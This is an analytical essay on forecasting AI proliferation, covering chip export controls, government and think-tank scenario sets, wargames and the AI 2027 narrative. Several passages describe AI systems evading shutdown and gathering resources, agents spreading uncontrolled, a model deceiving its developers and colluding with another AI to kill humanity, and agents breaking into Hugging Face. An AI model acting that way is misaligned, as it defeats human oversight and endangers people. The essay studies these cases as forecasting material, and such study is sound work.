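The US government has based several rules on forecasts about which states will be able to train advanced AI. In October 2022 it restricted exports to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment to make them. A few weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. The controls rested on the assumptions that China would not soon be able to make equivalent chips and that its AI developers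 would fall further behind without them.

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with versions for China that stayed within the US export limits. One of them, the H800, exchanged data with other chips more slowly than the restricted H100. The US government banned sales of the H800 to China too in October 2023.

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration extended export controls on AI chips to most of the world with the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule. It divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely cut off. Everyone else, including India, Poland, Israel and Saudi Arabia, faced a national cap equivalent to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, with larger allowances for approved companies and for governments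 that reached an agreement with the US. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, but exempted open weights.

Under the cap, a country that put its whole allowance of 50,000 H100s into one cluster could have trained a model as large as the ones whose weights the rule restricted. If an H100 performs about $4 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations per second during training, 50,000 of them perform $2 \times 10^{19}$ and take about two months to reach $10^{26}$. The cap would therefore mainly have affected the larger models that followed, and its usefulness depended on how quickly the compute needed to train a given model would fall.

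Critics of the rule predicted instead that buyers in the middle tier would turn to Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to take effect. It said the rule would stifle American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Because those requirements never took effect, nobody can tell which prediction was right.

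### DeepSeek and the expected Chinese lag

Later events have provided a better test of the forecast behind the 2022 export controls. In May 2024 Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, estimated that the United States led China in AI by two or three years. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, four months after OpenAI released its first.

DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 H800 chips, and that the final run cost about $5.6 million. That figure excludes earlier experiments, staff and the purchase of the chips. Critics of export controls argued that chip scarcity had only made Chinese developers more efficient. Defenders replied that DeepSeek had used chips the first version of the controls allowed, so its success showed that the limit had been badly set. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the company's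 main problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

R1 is strong evidence against a lag of several years, but it does not show that the controls had no effect. The equation for nuclear forecasts applies here too. Without the controls, Chinese developers might have been level with the leaders, or they might have been about where they were anyway. The controls may also affect how many customers a company can serve and how many experiments it can run more than they affect its best model. Z.ai's reported delays in 2026 due to a lack of chips fit this explanation.

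### The export debate in late 2026

In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a more powerful successor to the H100, to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues describe licensing records, published in November 2026, that show the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May. Tencent had permission to buy 150,000 of these chips and Alibaba 75,000, although the Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies.

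The total is more than seventeen times the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a country such as Poland, although the approved chips may differ in power from the H100s used to define the cap. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals therefore show what the government was willing to allow, but give little indication of what Chinese developers received.

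Chinese developers can also rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to deal with this. A revised bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Its supporters hope to attach parts of it to the annual defence bill, and House leaders of both parties have backed adding chip restrictions.

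Some chips may also reach China illegally. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company and a major Nvidia customer, is accused of helping to provide restricted chips to China. The *New York Times* reported that Commerce Department agents investigated it for months over suspected smuggling before the case went to the Justice Department. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to them. This administrative decision does not establish that the accusations are true.

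The amount of chip smuggling affects what DeepSeek and its successors can show about export controls. If many chips have been smuggled, weak enforcement partly explains China's short lag, and stricter enforcement might lengthen it. If few have, Chinese developers are doing well with legal chips, rented computing and Chinese hardware, and smuggling checks would change little. A permanent ban also relies on a long-term forecast of when Chinese manufacturers will make comparable chips, because the ban will be less useful after that.

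### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, consider a non-proliferation regime with rules on use to be the only multilateral option with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology, but they think it may work less well for AI. Only specialists handle nuclear materials, whereas ordinary people use AI every day and can carry software on everyday devices. Inspectors can count warheads without making them less useful, but a cyber weapon loses most of its value once another state knows about it.

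Chips are the closest equivalent to the uranium that planners wanted to control in 1946. They are physical, and a few firms or countries could restrict their supply at several points in the chain. But a model, unlike a bomb, can be stolen by copying it, so the owner still has the original. Controls on chips can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies a state can run at once, but they cannot recover the models it already has.

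Private companies also develop AI for customers around the world. In this respect AI is more like the railway, an example Horowitz uses, than the bomb. Armies valued railways for moving troops, but merchants wanted them for freight, and this demand helped dense networks spread so widely that no country could keep a lasting advantage. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz expects AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most of its uses for a similar reason.

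AI's civilian value also makes it harder to ask states to do without it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states help with nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. It could do so because a reactor is not a weapon, although some of the steps to making each overlap. A similar bargain would be harder to strike over a model such as GLM-5.3, because defenders and attackers want the same file.

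The 1963 forecasts of nuclear proliferation were too high largely because many states that could build a bomb decided against it. Few states will decide against having capable AI, so that error is not a good reason to lower forecasts of access to AI. Forecasts of its military use are more likely to be too high, because a state that has downloaded a model must also want to attack someone with it, and its armed forces must learn how.

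## Building a set of scenarios

American forecasters in the early 1960s predicted too many nuclear powers partly because they assumed that countries able to build nuclear weapons would do so. People who build scenarios try to avoid relying on a single factor like this. They list several factors that could each turn out differently, then work out which outcomes could occur together. The number of combinations soon becomes too large to write about. *General morphological analysis*, which the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s, is a systematic way to reduce it.

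### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) used this method in a hurry in 2023 to prepare for that November's AI Safety Summit. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes the steps. With advice from more than 70 experts, the office listed 27 uncertain factors, such as the supply of computing power and the level of global conflict. It then grouped them into five *critical uncertainties*, which are factors that greatly affect the outcome and are hard to predict: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation.

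For each critical uncertainty, the office described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. In one outcome for access, large technology companies own the best models and control who can use them. In the other, start-ups and open-source groups have models that people can run locally.

Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give $2^5 = 32$ combinations. To remove the incoherent ones, the office checked whether each outcome could occur together with each outcome of the other uncertainties. This took 40 judgements, four for each of the ten pairs of uncertainties. Rejecting one pair of outcomes removes a quarter of the original combinations, however many two-outcome uncertainties there are. For example, if the office decided that open access and high safety could not occur together, it would remove $2^3 = 8$ of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties could still go either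 way.

The tests left 13 combinations. Experts voted on these to help pick five that were diverse and interesting enough to develop. The office then wrote a narrative for each and scored it from 1 to 5 on every uncertainty.

### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a new set of scenarios based on six uncertainties. The office separated job losses from AI adoption, since businesses can use AI widely without replacing many workers. Six uncertainties with five possible scores each give $5^6 = 15{,}625$ combinations, too many to compare one by one. The office adapted four of its earlier scenarios and replaced the fifth.

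The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the office considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 therefore still means AI substantially more capable than in 2026. On the security axis, formerly called safety, a high score means that systems behave as intended and misuse is less frequent and less severe. The table gives the scores for three of the uncertainties.

| Year | Scenario | Capability | Access or distribution | Safety or security |
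|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 2023 | AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2023 | AI "Wild West" | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| 2023 | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| 2023 | AI Disappoints | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2026 | Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2026 | Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2026 | Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2026 | Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 |
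| 2026 | Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The five scenarios in the 2023 set always pair wide access with poor safety and narrow access with good safety. A department that tested a plan against them could not tell whether wide access itself caused a problem, or whether the plan would also fail if only a few companies controlled unsafe models. Take-Off partly fixes this by combining narrow distribution with the worst possible security score, but neither set has a scenario with wide distribution and good security.

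### Slow Burn and Open Frontier

The systems in Slow Burn and Open Frontier are almost identical. In both scenarios, progress slows after 2028. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity, but people are still better at open-ended work and sometimes have to step in. Even models with the lowest capability score could therefore still do harm.

AI spreads differently in Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, which scores 3 for distribution (2 in an annex to the scenarios), a fall in the AI market in 2028 wipes out many start-ups. Open-weight models get closer to closed ones, price competition makes AI affordable, and the United States keeps a narrow lead. In Open Frontier, which scores 5, conflict in East Asia and export controls limit the supply of chips. Businesses turn to open-weight models because they are cheaper and need less compute. The gap between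 open and closed models narrows considerably, the leading developers lose value, and Chinese systems become the default outside the United States and Europe.

Slow Burn scores 4 for security and Open Frontier scores 2. Attackers in Slow Burn often use AI, but defenders use it to find and fix flaws and to write software with far fewer bugs, so defence generally keeps pace. Agents sometimes delete a user's emails, and attackers sometimes hijack an agent. The worst damage is to public trust, which hostile states erode by using agents to persuade voters online.

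In the Open Frontier scenario, wider distribution of models worsens security. Nobody can monitor what people do with a downloaded model, and users can easily remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it. States and criminal groups use such models to automate cyber campaigns that last for weeks. Businesses give cheap open models considerable access and autonomy, and operators occasionally lose control of a system, which then gathers resources and evades shutdown. Western regulators have little power over the Chinese developers whose models much of the world relies on.

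This is not a controlled comparison, because the scores for adoption and job losses also rise from 1 to 3 and the score for global cooperation falls from 3 to 2. Some of the extra attacks might come from worse relations between states, and some of the accidents from businesses giving AI more autonomy.

The result mainly depends on the assumption that attackers gain more than defenders when everyone can get a capable model. Defenders can download the same models, and whatever allowed them to fix flaws quickly in Slow Burn should still be available in Open Frontier. For security to get this much worse with equally capable models, something has to stop defenders from using them as effectively as attackers do. The Government Office for Science's evidence for its scenarios suggests that open models are harder to monitor, but also that outside researchers can test them more thoroughly and study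 how they work. The office assumes that the first effect is larger.

That seems right for organisations that are slow to repair their systems. Many hospitals would take much longer to install a published fix than an attacker with GLM-5.3 would take to turn it into an exploit. It is less convincing for a technology company that can patch within hours. Hugging Face, for example, defended itself with an open Chinese model.

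### A different explanation for the same harm

*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), describes a similar pair of futures, but they depend on a different cause. Both are possible endings to a plateau in AI progress. In "A bright winter", the results of a huge training run fall short of its developer's expectations. Open models keep prices low. Cybercrime rises, but large companies and essential services protect themselves with AI defences.

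In "Decentralised mayhem", the same training run succeeds, and an open-weight developer matches the result four months later. The developer is worried about misuse, so it adds safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning and withholds the software that turns its model into a reliable agent. Other people soon build the missing software, and in December 2027 a research group breaks the safeguards. Ransomware then overwhelms shops, delivery networks and local governments.

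People can download capable models in both endings. Security fails when a jump in capability reaches an open model and its safeguards do not hold. An official who finds this explanation more convincing than Open Frontier has good reason to fund research on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. If the UK office is right that distribution alone causes much of the damage, speeding up repairs in hospitals and councils is more urgent.

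### How CFG chose its scenarios

CFG presents its scenarios in terms of two variables: whether progress is fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competitors develop advanced AI. These give four combinations, but CFG has five scenarios, called Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Takeoff. Each has two endings.

There are more scenarios than combinations of the two variables because those variables are only a guide for readers. CFG started with 25 parameters and kept the nine that it thought would add the most distinct variation. It treated each as a yes-or-no question, such as whether anyone has published the weights of a model trained with more than $10^{27}$ operations. Nine questions give $2^9 = 512$ combinations of answers.

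CFG lists four rules for removing combinations. Three of the nine parameters are automated AI research, a method for keeping very capable AI aligned with its developers' goals, and an intense race between the US and Chinese governments. The rules leave five of the eight ways to combine these. They also leave seven of the eight ways to combine a clear front-runner, a narrow US lead over China and an international safety agreement, and three of the four for open weights and guardrails against misuse. No rule applies to the ninth parameter, whether AI agents are economically useful. The number that remains is therefore

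$$5 \times 7 \times 3 \times 2 = 210$$

CFG started with a complete list of futures and narrowed it to about ten by grouping similar ones and judging which mattered most to policymakers. Most of the selection was therefore a matter of judgement.

One of CFG's rules excluded futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. CFG left these out because it thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, not because it considered them unlikely. The link between powerful open models and misuse in its scenarios is therefore not evidence of how likely misuse is.

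Another rule may have removed more than CFG intended. It excludes scenarios that combine a clear front-runner with a narrow US lead over China, unless there is an international agreement. A lead counts as narrow if the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. Taken literally, this definition also covers a Chinese developer being two years ahead of everyone, so the rule excludes a future in which China dominates.

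### Scenarios organised by government response

Officials add a policy to the UK scenarios and see what changes, while CFG's scenarios already include government actions. In both endings of Big AI, for instance, the United States in 2027 restricts open-weight models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. The effect on Europe depends largely on what Europe built beforehand. In one ending, it has a competitive developer and its own large computing cluster, so it can resist American pressure. In the other, European businesses have no good alternative when American companies suspend their services.

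The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes four scenarios, defined by what governments do. In the first, countries work together to build the legal and technical means to halt dangerous AI development, and then use them. In the second, the US government runs a national project to develop advanced AI first and control it worldwide. In the third, governments continue to regulate companies lightly. In the fourth, rival states use sabotage and the threat of it to hold back each other's AI development.

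MIRI's four scenarios suit a government choosing an overall strategy, because each scenario is a strategy whose dangers the government can examine. They are less useful for a ministry that has to adapt to choices made by others. MIRI prefers the coordinated halt, while the UK office does not say which of its scenarios it prefers. Readers who doubt MIRI's view of the danger will probably also doubt its comparison of the four scenarios.

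### The three-axis framework

Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman published *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. The essay organises possible futures around questions that American strategists tend to answer without realising it.

In their framework, Sullivan and Feldman ask whether AI progress leads to superintelligence or stops at a more limited level for a long time, whether copying a breakthrough is easy or hard, and whether China is racing to the frontier or concentrating on using AI widely. Each question has two answers, which gives eight possible worlds. Sullivan and Feldman keep all eight, so they can change one answer at a time, which the UK pair does not allow.

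The two worlds in which superintelligence is achievable and China is racing to build it differ in how hard it is to catch up with the leader. If catching up is hard, whoever gets there first may keep a lasting advantage. The United States would then tighten export controls as far as it could enforce them, protect its model weights from theft and perhaps start a national programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. If catching up is easy, rivals would quickly copy whatever a national champion built, so the government would do better to prepare its networks, infrastructure and defences against biological attack for the wide spread of dangerous AI. In that world, chip controls would achieve almost nothing if China had good chips of its own, but they could still delay followers who relied on theft or distillation.

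How easy it is to catch up depends on the speed of progress, though. With a six-month lag, the leader's model can handle tasks about 1.4 times as long as the follower's if the length of tasks models can handle doubles every year, but 8 times as long if it doubles every two months. The same lag could therefore count as easy to close when progress is slow but hard to close when it is fast. Sullivan and Feldman accept that reality is less binary than their diagram, and that American policy can itself make catching up easier or harder.

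### Who chooses the axes

Scenario writers choose axes based on what they are responsible for. Job loss is one of the UK's six uncertainties because a British government would have to deal with the unemployment. CFG dropped it because it saw job loss as a consequence of other factors. Sullivan and Feldman have an axis for China's strategy because they define success as the United States keeping its advantage.

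A British official might want one axis of the scenarios to be whether the United States will keep selling its best AI models to Britain. The Government Office for Science instead assumes it will, at least in the scenarios with more adoption and job losses. In June 2026, the month the Office published its scenarios, the US government blocked foreign access to Claude Fable 5.

The UK office held workshops on its scenarios with 13 government departments and consulted reviewers from universities, think tanks and companies, including Google DeepMind and IBM. CFG excluded people with direct ties to industry. Its advisers included two people from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the single-storyline scenario AI 2027. At least two researchers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, advised both CFG and the UK office, and CFG took the UK's use of morphological analysis as support for its own. Similar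 scenarios in the two sets are therefore weaker evidence than if two unconnected groups had reached them.

Members of the public had less influence. GO-Science asked a small group for their views on the five scenarios in the 2023 set after it had chosen them. The group considered safety more important than capability and found risks easier to imagine than benefits.

### What the UK scenarios leave out

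The Government Office for Science leaves UK policy out of its scenarios so that officials can test their own policies against them. This is a sensible answer to the problem with Kennedy's nuclear forecasts, because the scenarios at least describe what might happen if Britain did nothing new.

The GO-Science scenarios are gloomier than a forecast should be. GO-Science deliberately left mostly favourable futures out of the 2023 set because most of its experts thought that reaching one would take government action, but it also called it implausible that the UK would do nothing before 2030. The 2026 set adds Augmented Growth, a more hopeful scenario in which the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance agree on shared safety standards. Britain belongs to the Five Eyes, so this scenario already includes a form of British policy. A department testing a plan for international standards would first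 have to remove that agreement, which the scenario's security score of 5 partly depends on.

Neither UK set gives likelihoods. CFG considered adding them but decided to keep readers' attention on the decisions that could lead to each future. The cost of leaving them out becomes clear when a measure helps in only one scenario. If a measure costs $c$ and prevents damage worth $b$ in a scenario with probability $p$, it is worth its cost on average when

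$$p > \frac{c}{b}$$

Suppose a backup system for hospitals costs £100 million and would prevent £1 billion of damage, but only in the Open Frontier scenario. It is worth buying if that scenario has more than a 10 per cent chance of happening. The scenario can help officials estimate the damage, but they have to get the probability elsewhere. A reason to think the probability is above or below 10 per cent may be enough. Without that, they may treat five scenarios as equally likely, which would give Open Frontier a 20 per cent chance and make the system seem worth buying for no good reason.

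### The 2023 set and later events

The 2023 scenarios run to 2030, so it is too early to judge their endings, but some of their starting points are already out of date. GO-Science was right that a few large companies would stay at the frontier and that open models could not be discounted. But the low end of its capability axis was AI that only responds to requests under human oversight, and AI agents had passed that point well before the 2026 revision. GO-Science cites METR's estimate that the length of software task a frontier model can complete about half the time rose from four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It therefore replaced the AI Disappoints scenario with Slow Burn, in which even disappointing AI is very capable.

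Grouping the uncertainties also hid a combination that turned out to matter. The open end of the 2023 access axis grouped open models with smaller start-ups, low computing needs and plentiful chips. By 2026 many of the best open-weight models came from large Chinese developers that could not get enough chips, and some were far too big to run on a home computer. This combination fits neither end of the axis. The original list of 27 had separate entries for open models, market structure and limits on compute, so the problem came from grouping them. The 2026 set helps by moving limits on compute to the capability axis.

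The 2023 set gave good safety scores to every scenario in which a few companies controlled AI. But in July 2026, agents from OpenAI, one of those companies, broke into Hugging Face. A month earlier, the UK office had published Take-Off, a scenario that combines narrow distribution with poor security. The incident was far smaller than the disaster in Take-Off, but it shows why planners needed a scenario with that combination.

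### Testing plans

A scenario can be useful even if it doesn't come true. The Government Office for Science describes its scenarios as tools for testing plans and says the real future will mix elements of several. For example, a ministry may have found a real weakness in its plan by testing it against the scenario AI Disappoints, even though AI did not disappoint. The office reports that departments across government have used the 2023 set, which is evidence that officials find scenarios useful, but not that scenarios led them to better decisions.

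The reply does not address gaps in the set, because a test can only find problems that the scenarios contain. Open Frontier is the only 2026 scenario with wide distribution, and its security is poor. Restricting open-weight models will therefore tend to look helpful, and giving hospitals open models for their own defence will tend to look risky. Officials might treat these results as findings, though they follow largely from the assumption that attackers gain more than defenders. They could check by writing a version of Open Frontier in which defence keeps pace. If the restriction still looked worthwhile, the case for it would be much stronger.

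The office encourages departments to adapt its scenarios. The Department of Health and Social Care, for example, assumed that AI would be advanced and tested its policies only against Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It left out Slow Burn and Open Frontier because of their low capability scores, although AI outperforms experts at cybersecurity in both. Its test therefore omitted the risk, found only in Open Frontier, that anyone who wants to attack a hospital can download a model close to the frontier.

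## Wargames and narrative scenarios

The UK's Open Frontier scenario describes the world in 2030 and outlines how it came about. A department can test a plan against it, but nobody in the scenario responds to the plan. If Britain restricted open-weight models, for example, the scenario's Chinese developers and criminal groups would carry on as written. The scenario is also vague about the order of events. A hospital needs to know whether attackers will get a capable model before or after it has replaced its old servers, and it can't learn this from a score for 2030.

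In a wargame, people play governments or companies and make decisions as events unfold, often responding to each other's moves. A narrative scenario is a single dated story in which each event follows from earlier ones. Both methods cover far fewer futures than a grid of critical uncertainties, but they can show how one step makes the next easier or harder.

### Four teams and a technology tree

Researchers in Cambridge and Oxford began developing the game Intelligence Rising in 2018, mainly to teach people about the risks of a race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

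Most games had 8 to 12 players, split into four teams representing the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or bribing a rival's engineers, and describes them in its own words. It also divides its research effort among projects on a "technology tree", which shows how AI advances depend on one another.

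Teams choose their actions without seeing the other teams' choices, and they can keep their own choices secret. A facilitator then works out all the results at once, using each team's budget, its scores for soft, hard and cyber power, and often a dice roll. The facilitator also adds events that no team chose, including a US presidential election every second turn and harms caused by new AI products. The most advanced technology in the game is an AI system that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A team that deploys one has to roll the dice to find out whether it is safe.

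Theft of model weights or research secrets was one of the most common events. Late in the game, one bloc often led in AI research and the other in cyber power, so a successful theft on the last turn could wipe out a lead. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying its system. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and when they did, at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. Negotiations that began near the end mostly failed for lack of time. The best outcomes came from early cooperation between states, and sometimes from a pause before anyone reached the top of the technology tree.

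In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced system a chance to delay for safety reasons. No team took it, although many players already knew about AI risk and had spent much of the game telling others how important safety was.

The game's rules explain some of these patterns. Cyber power is one of only four resources, and hacking can win the game, so we should expect players to steal. The evidence is also limited, because facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest, the paper relies mostly on the memories of three facilitators, who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper. Each listed the patterns they remembered, and the three then grouped them jointly in a session led by a fourth author.

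### A crisis in two turns

The US research organisation RAND uses a much shorter format for its "Day After AGI" exercises. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Ten to 16 participants meet for two hours, without preparation. In the exercises RAND has described in most detail, they play the senior officials who advise the US president on national security (the Principals Committee), and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. They must recommend a response to a crisis in each of two turns.

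*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. In the first turn, a huge cyberattack hits the United States, and nobody knows who is behind it. In the second, set about a week later, the committee learns that the attackers are uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer systems worldwide.

Participants wanted very different, sometimes incompatible, responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. A committee that retaliated against China in the first turn would learn in the second that it had hit the wrong target. Participants therefore wanted a way to analyse AI models and trace attacks quickly, which they thought might require help from AI companies because most of the experts work there. They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure and a plan, written in advance, for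 finding and shutting down compromised machines.

In a second scenario, Two Moonshots, the committee hears that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then claims to have reached it and asks the government for support. Over six runs, Predd, Chessen and Smith (*Infinite Potential*, 2025) found that the advice depended heavily on what participants already believed. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with China.

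RAND writes both turns in advance, and nobody plays China. The exercises therefore test how officials cope when information arrives in a particular order, and they reveal little about how a rival would respond. Because the format is light, RAND can repeat it with many groups. Girven, writing in the RAND team's newsletter, counts 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes a later scenario about the accidental release of an AI-designed virus, which had 119 participants over ten runs.

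### A workshop without opponents

On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a day-long exercise in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the industry. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes groups discussing finished scenarios for 2030 that participants had received in a background paper. It mentions no assigned roles, turns or injected events, so the exercise was closer to a scenario workshop than a wargame.

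The organisers combined five levels of AI capability with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. They picked five of the 30 combinations, favouring extreme ones that they thought governments had neglected. In the mildest scenario, AI capabilities stall, but the group discussing it still expected great changes in national security as more people adopted existing tools.

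Another group considered a future in which an American company controls the only superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything. They identified nuclear war as the main risk, because a rival might strike before the gap in power grew too large, and they added that the rival would only have to believe the superintelligence existed. The Ottawa group identified much the same danger as the players of Intelligence Rising, but through discussion alone, without having to decide under time pressure whether to launch the attack.

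Participants in the exercises portrayed China differently. The Ottawa group that discussed a superintelligence controlled by China found no benefits, and some contributors called it the worst thing that could happen. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, players who took the role of the Chinese government usually gave safety at least as much attention as those playing the Americans. Most of the players came from Europe and the United States. Neither result is good evidence of how the Chinese government would behave.

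### One story with two endings

*AI 2027* is a narrative scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025. They wrote it one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and each time asking what would plausibly happen next, until they reached an ending. Then they discarded the draft and started again. They based the scenario on trends in computing power, separate forecasts on topics such as security and the speed of AI research, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 wargames they ran.

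The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which uses its AI agents to speed up its research. Each generation of agents helps build the next, so progress accelerates. China has fewer chips and brings its main AI developers together around one company, DeepCent. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. The US government tightens security at OpenBrain and launches cyberattacks on DeepCent, and both governments come to see AI mainly as a contest with the other.

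The theft makes a later decision much harder. In the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that a newer model, Agent-4, is deceiving them, and somebody leaks this to the press. A committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to stop using the model. DeepCent is only about two months behind, so the United States could lose its lead if OpenBrain paused even briefly.

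The story then splits into two endings. In one, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which designs a successor loyal to itself instead of to people. The successor makes a deal with its Chinese counterpart, and in 2030 the AI systems kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee shuts Agent-4 down and has researchers build models whose reasoning people can follow. The United States keeps its lead by pooling its companies' computing power, then makes a deal with China. Humanity survives, but a small group of Americans ends up with enormous power. The fatal ending was written first, though it wasn't planned, and the other was added to describe a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point.

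*AI 2027* connects stolen weights, a close race and an unsafe model, which a grid could list as three separate factors. Officials can then examine how one affects another. If better security had stopped the theft in February, the committee would probably have had more time in the autumn. Protecting model weights could therefore make a later pause easier, which is easy to miss if one sees theft only as a loss to the company.

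### The pace of events since publication

Because the story contains dates and numbers, its authors can compare it with what happened. Early in 2026 they graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on measures such as benchmark scores had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. In July they revised their estimate of the pace towards 75 per cent, and an update in August put it at 70 to 90 per cent.

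All three figures compare the speed of real progress with the speed in the story. They do not measure the share of predictions that came true or the chance of either ending. At 65 per cent of the story's pace, changes that take a year in the story take about 18 months in reality. At 70 to 90 per cent, they take 13 to 17 months. If the August range held from publication onwards, the committee's decision would move from October 2027 to between January and November 2028.

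That calculation assumes a steady ratio, but most of the dramatic events in *AI 2027* depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research during 2027. Progress in 2025 and early 2026 cannot show whether this will happen. The authors also graded their own predictions, and the average depends on which ones they included and how they weighted them.

A figure for the pace also doesn't measure whether the story has the right actors and events, and *AI 2027* leaves out several that appeared in 2026. Open-weight models have almost no part in the story, where China's crucial gain comes from a secret theft, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 for anyone to download about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Several Chinese developers were competing with one another, whereas in the story the government has brought them together by then. OpenAI and Anthropic were close rivals at the American frontier,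 while the story gives OpenBrain a clear lead. The story's great public alarm about an AI system that its developer cannot control comes from a leaked memo in October 2027, but the real warning came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

A government that had planned only for the events in *AI 2027* would have focused on protecting a few companies from spies. It would have been largely unprepared for a model that criminals and hospitals could download on the same day.

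### Gaps in plans and the chance of events

Wargames are better at finding gaps in plans than at estimating probabilities, because officials can check afterwards whether a gap is real. When participants in Robot Insurgency asked for a plan to find and shut down compromised machines, officials could check whether the government had one. If there was none, a single run of the game would have been enough to reveal a real problem, however unlikely the crisis was.

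Counting what players do is much less informative. If all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had reached the final decision and were random samples of possible futures, the fact that nobody delayed deployment would suggest that the chance of a delay was below about 7 per cent. But the same few people designed and ran all the games, and in at least 25 of them most of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Players also know that a bad roll cannot cause a real catastrophe. A chief executive who could cause one might be more cautious, or might be less cautious because real money was at stake.

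RAND plans to look for trends once it has run a scenario often enough, to judge which policies are best. A hundred runs of Two Moonshots could show how officials with different beliefs respond to the same news, but not how likely China is to start the programme in the scenario, because RAND scripts it into every run.

Detailed stories also mislead, because each added event makes a story less likely but often more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 professional forecasters to estimate the chance of various events in the following year. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Others estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group's average estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together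 cannot be more likely than one of them alone.

The effect grows as the story gets longer. If a narrative has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is $0.8^{10}$, or about 11 per cent. A reader who finds every step of *AI 2027* believable may still greatly overestimate the chance that the whole scenario happens.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that the authors disagreed about timing, and that *AI 2027* depicts AGI arriving at roughly the most likely date. Their median dates, by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving, were somewhat later. These dates are compatible because if 2027 had a 15 per cent chance and every other year had less, 2027 would be the most likely year, but AGI would still probably arrive in a different one. The title makes this easy to overlook. The authors also planned to offer prizes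 for the best alternative scenarios, which would give readers other detailed stories to compare with theirs.

Kokotajlo's earlier, less thorough scenario, written in 2021, correctly anticipated the rise of chatbots, broad controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. This is good evidence that careful narratives can identify important developments years ahead. But one success does not show how reliable the method is, because readers are more likely to hear about a scenario that did well than about the many that did badly.

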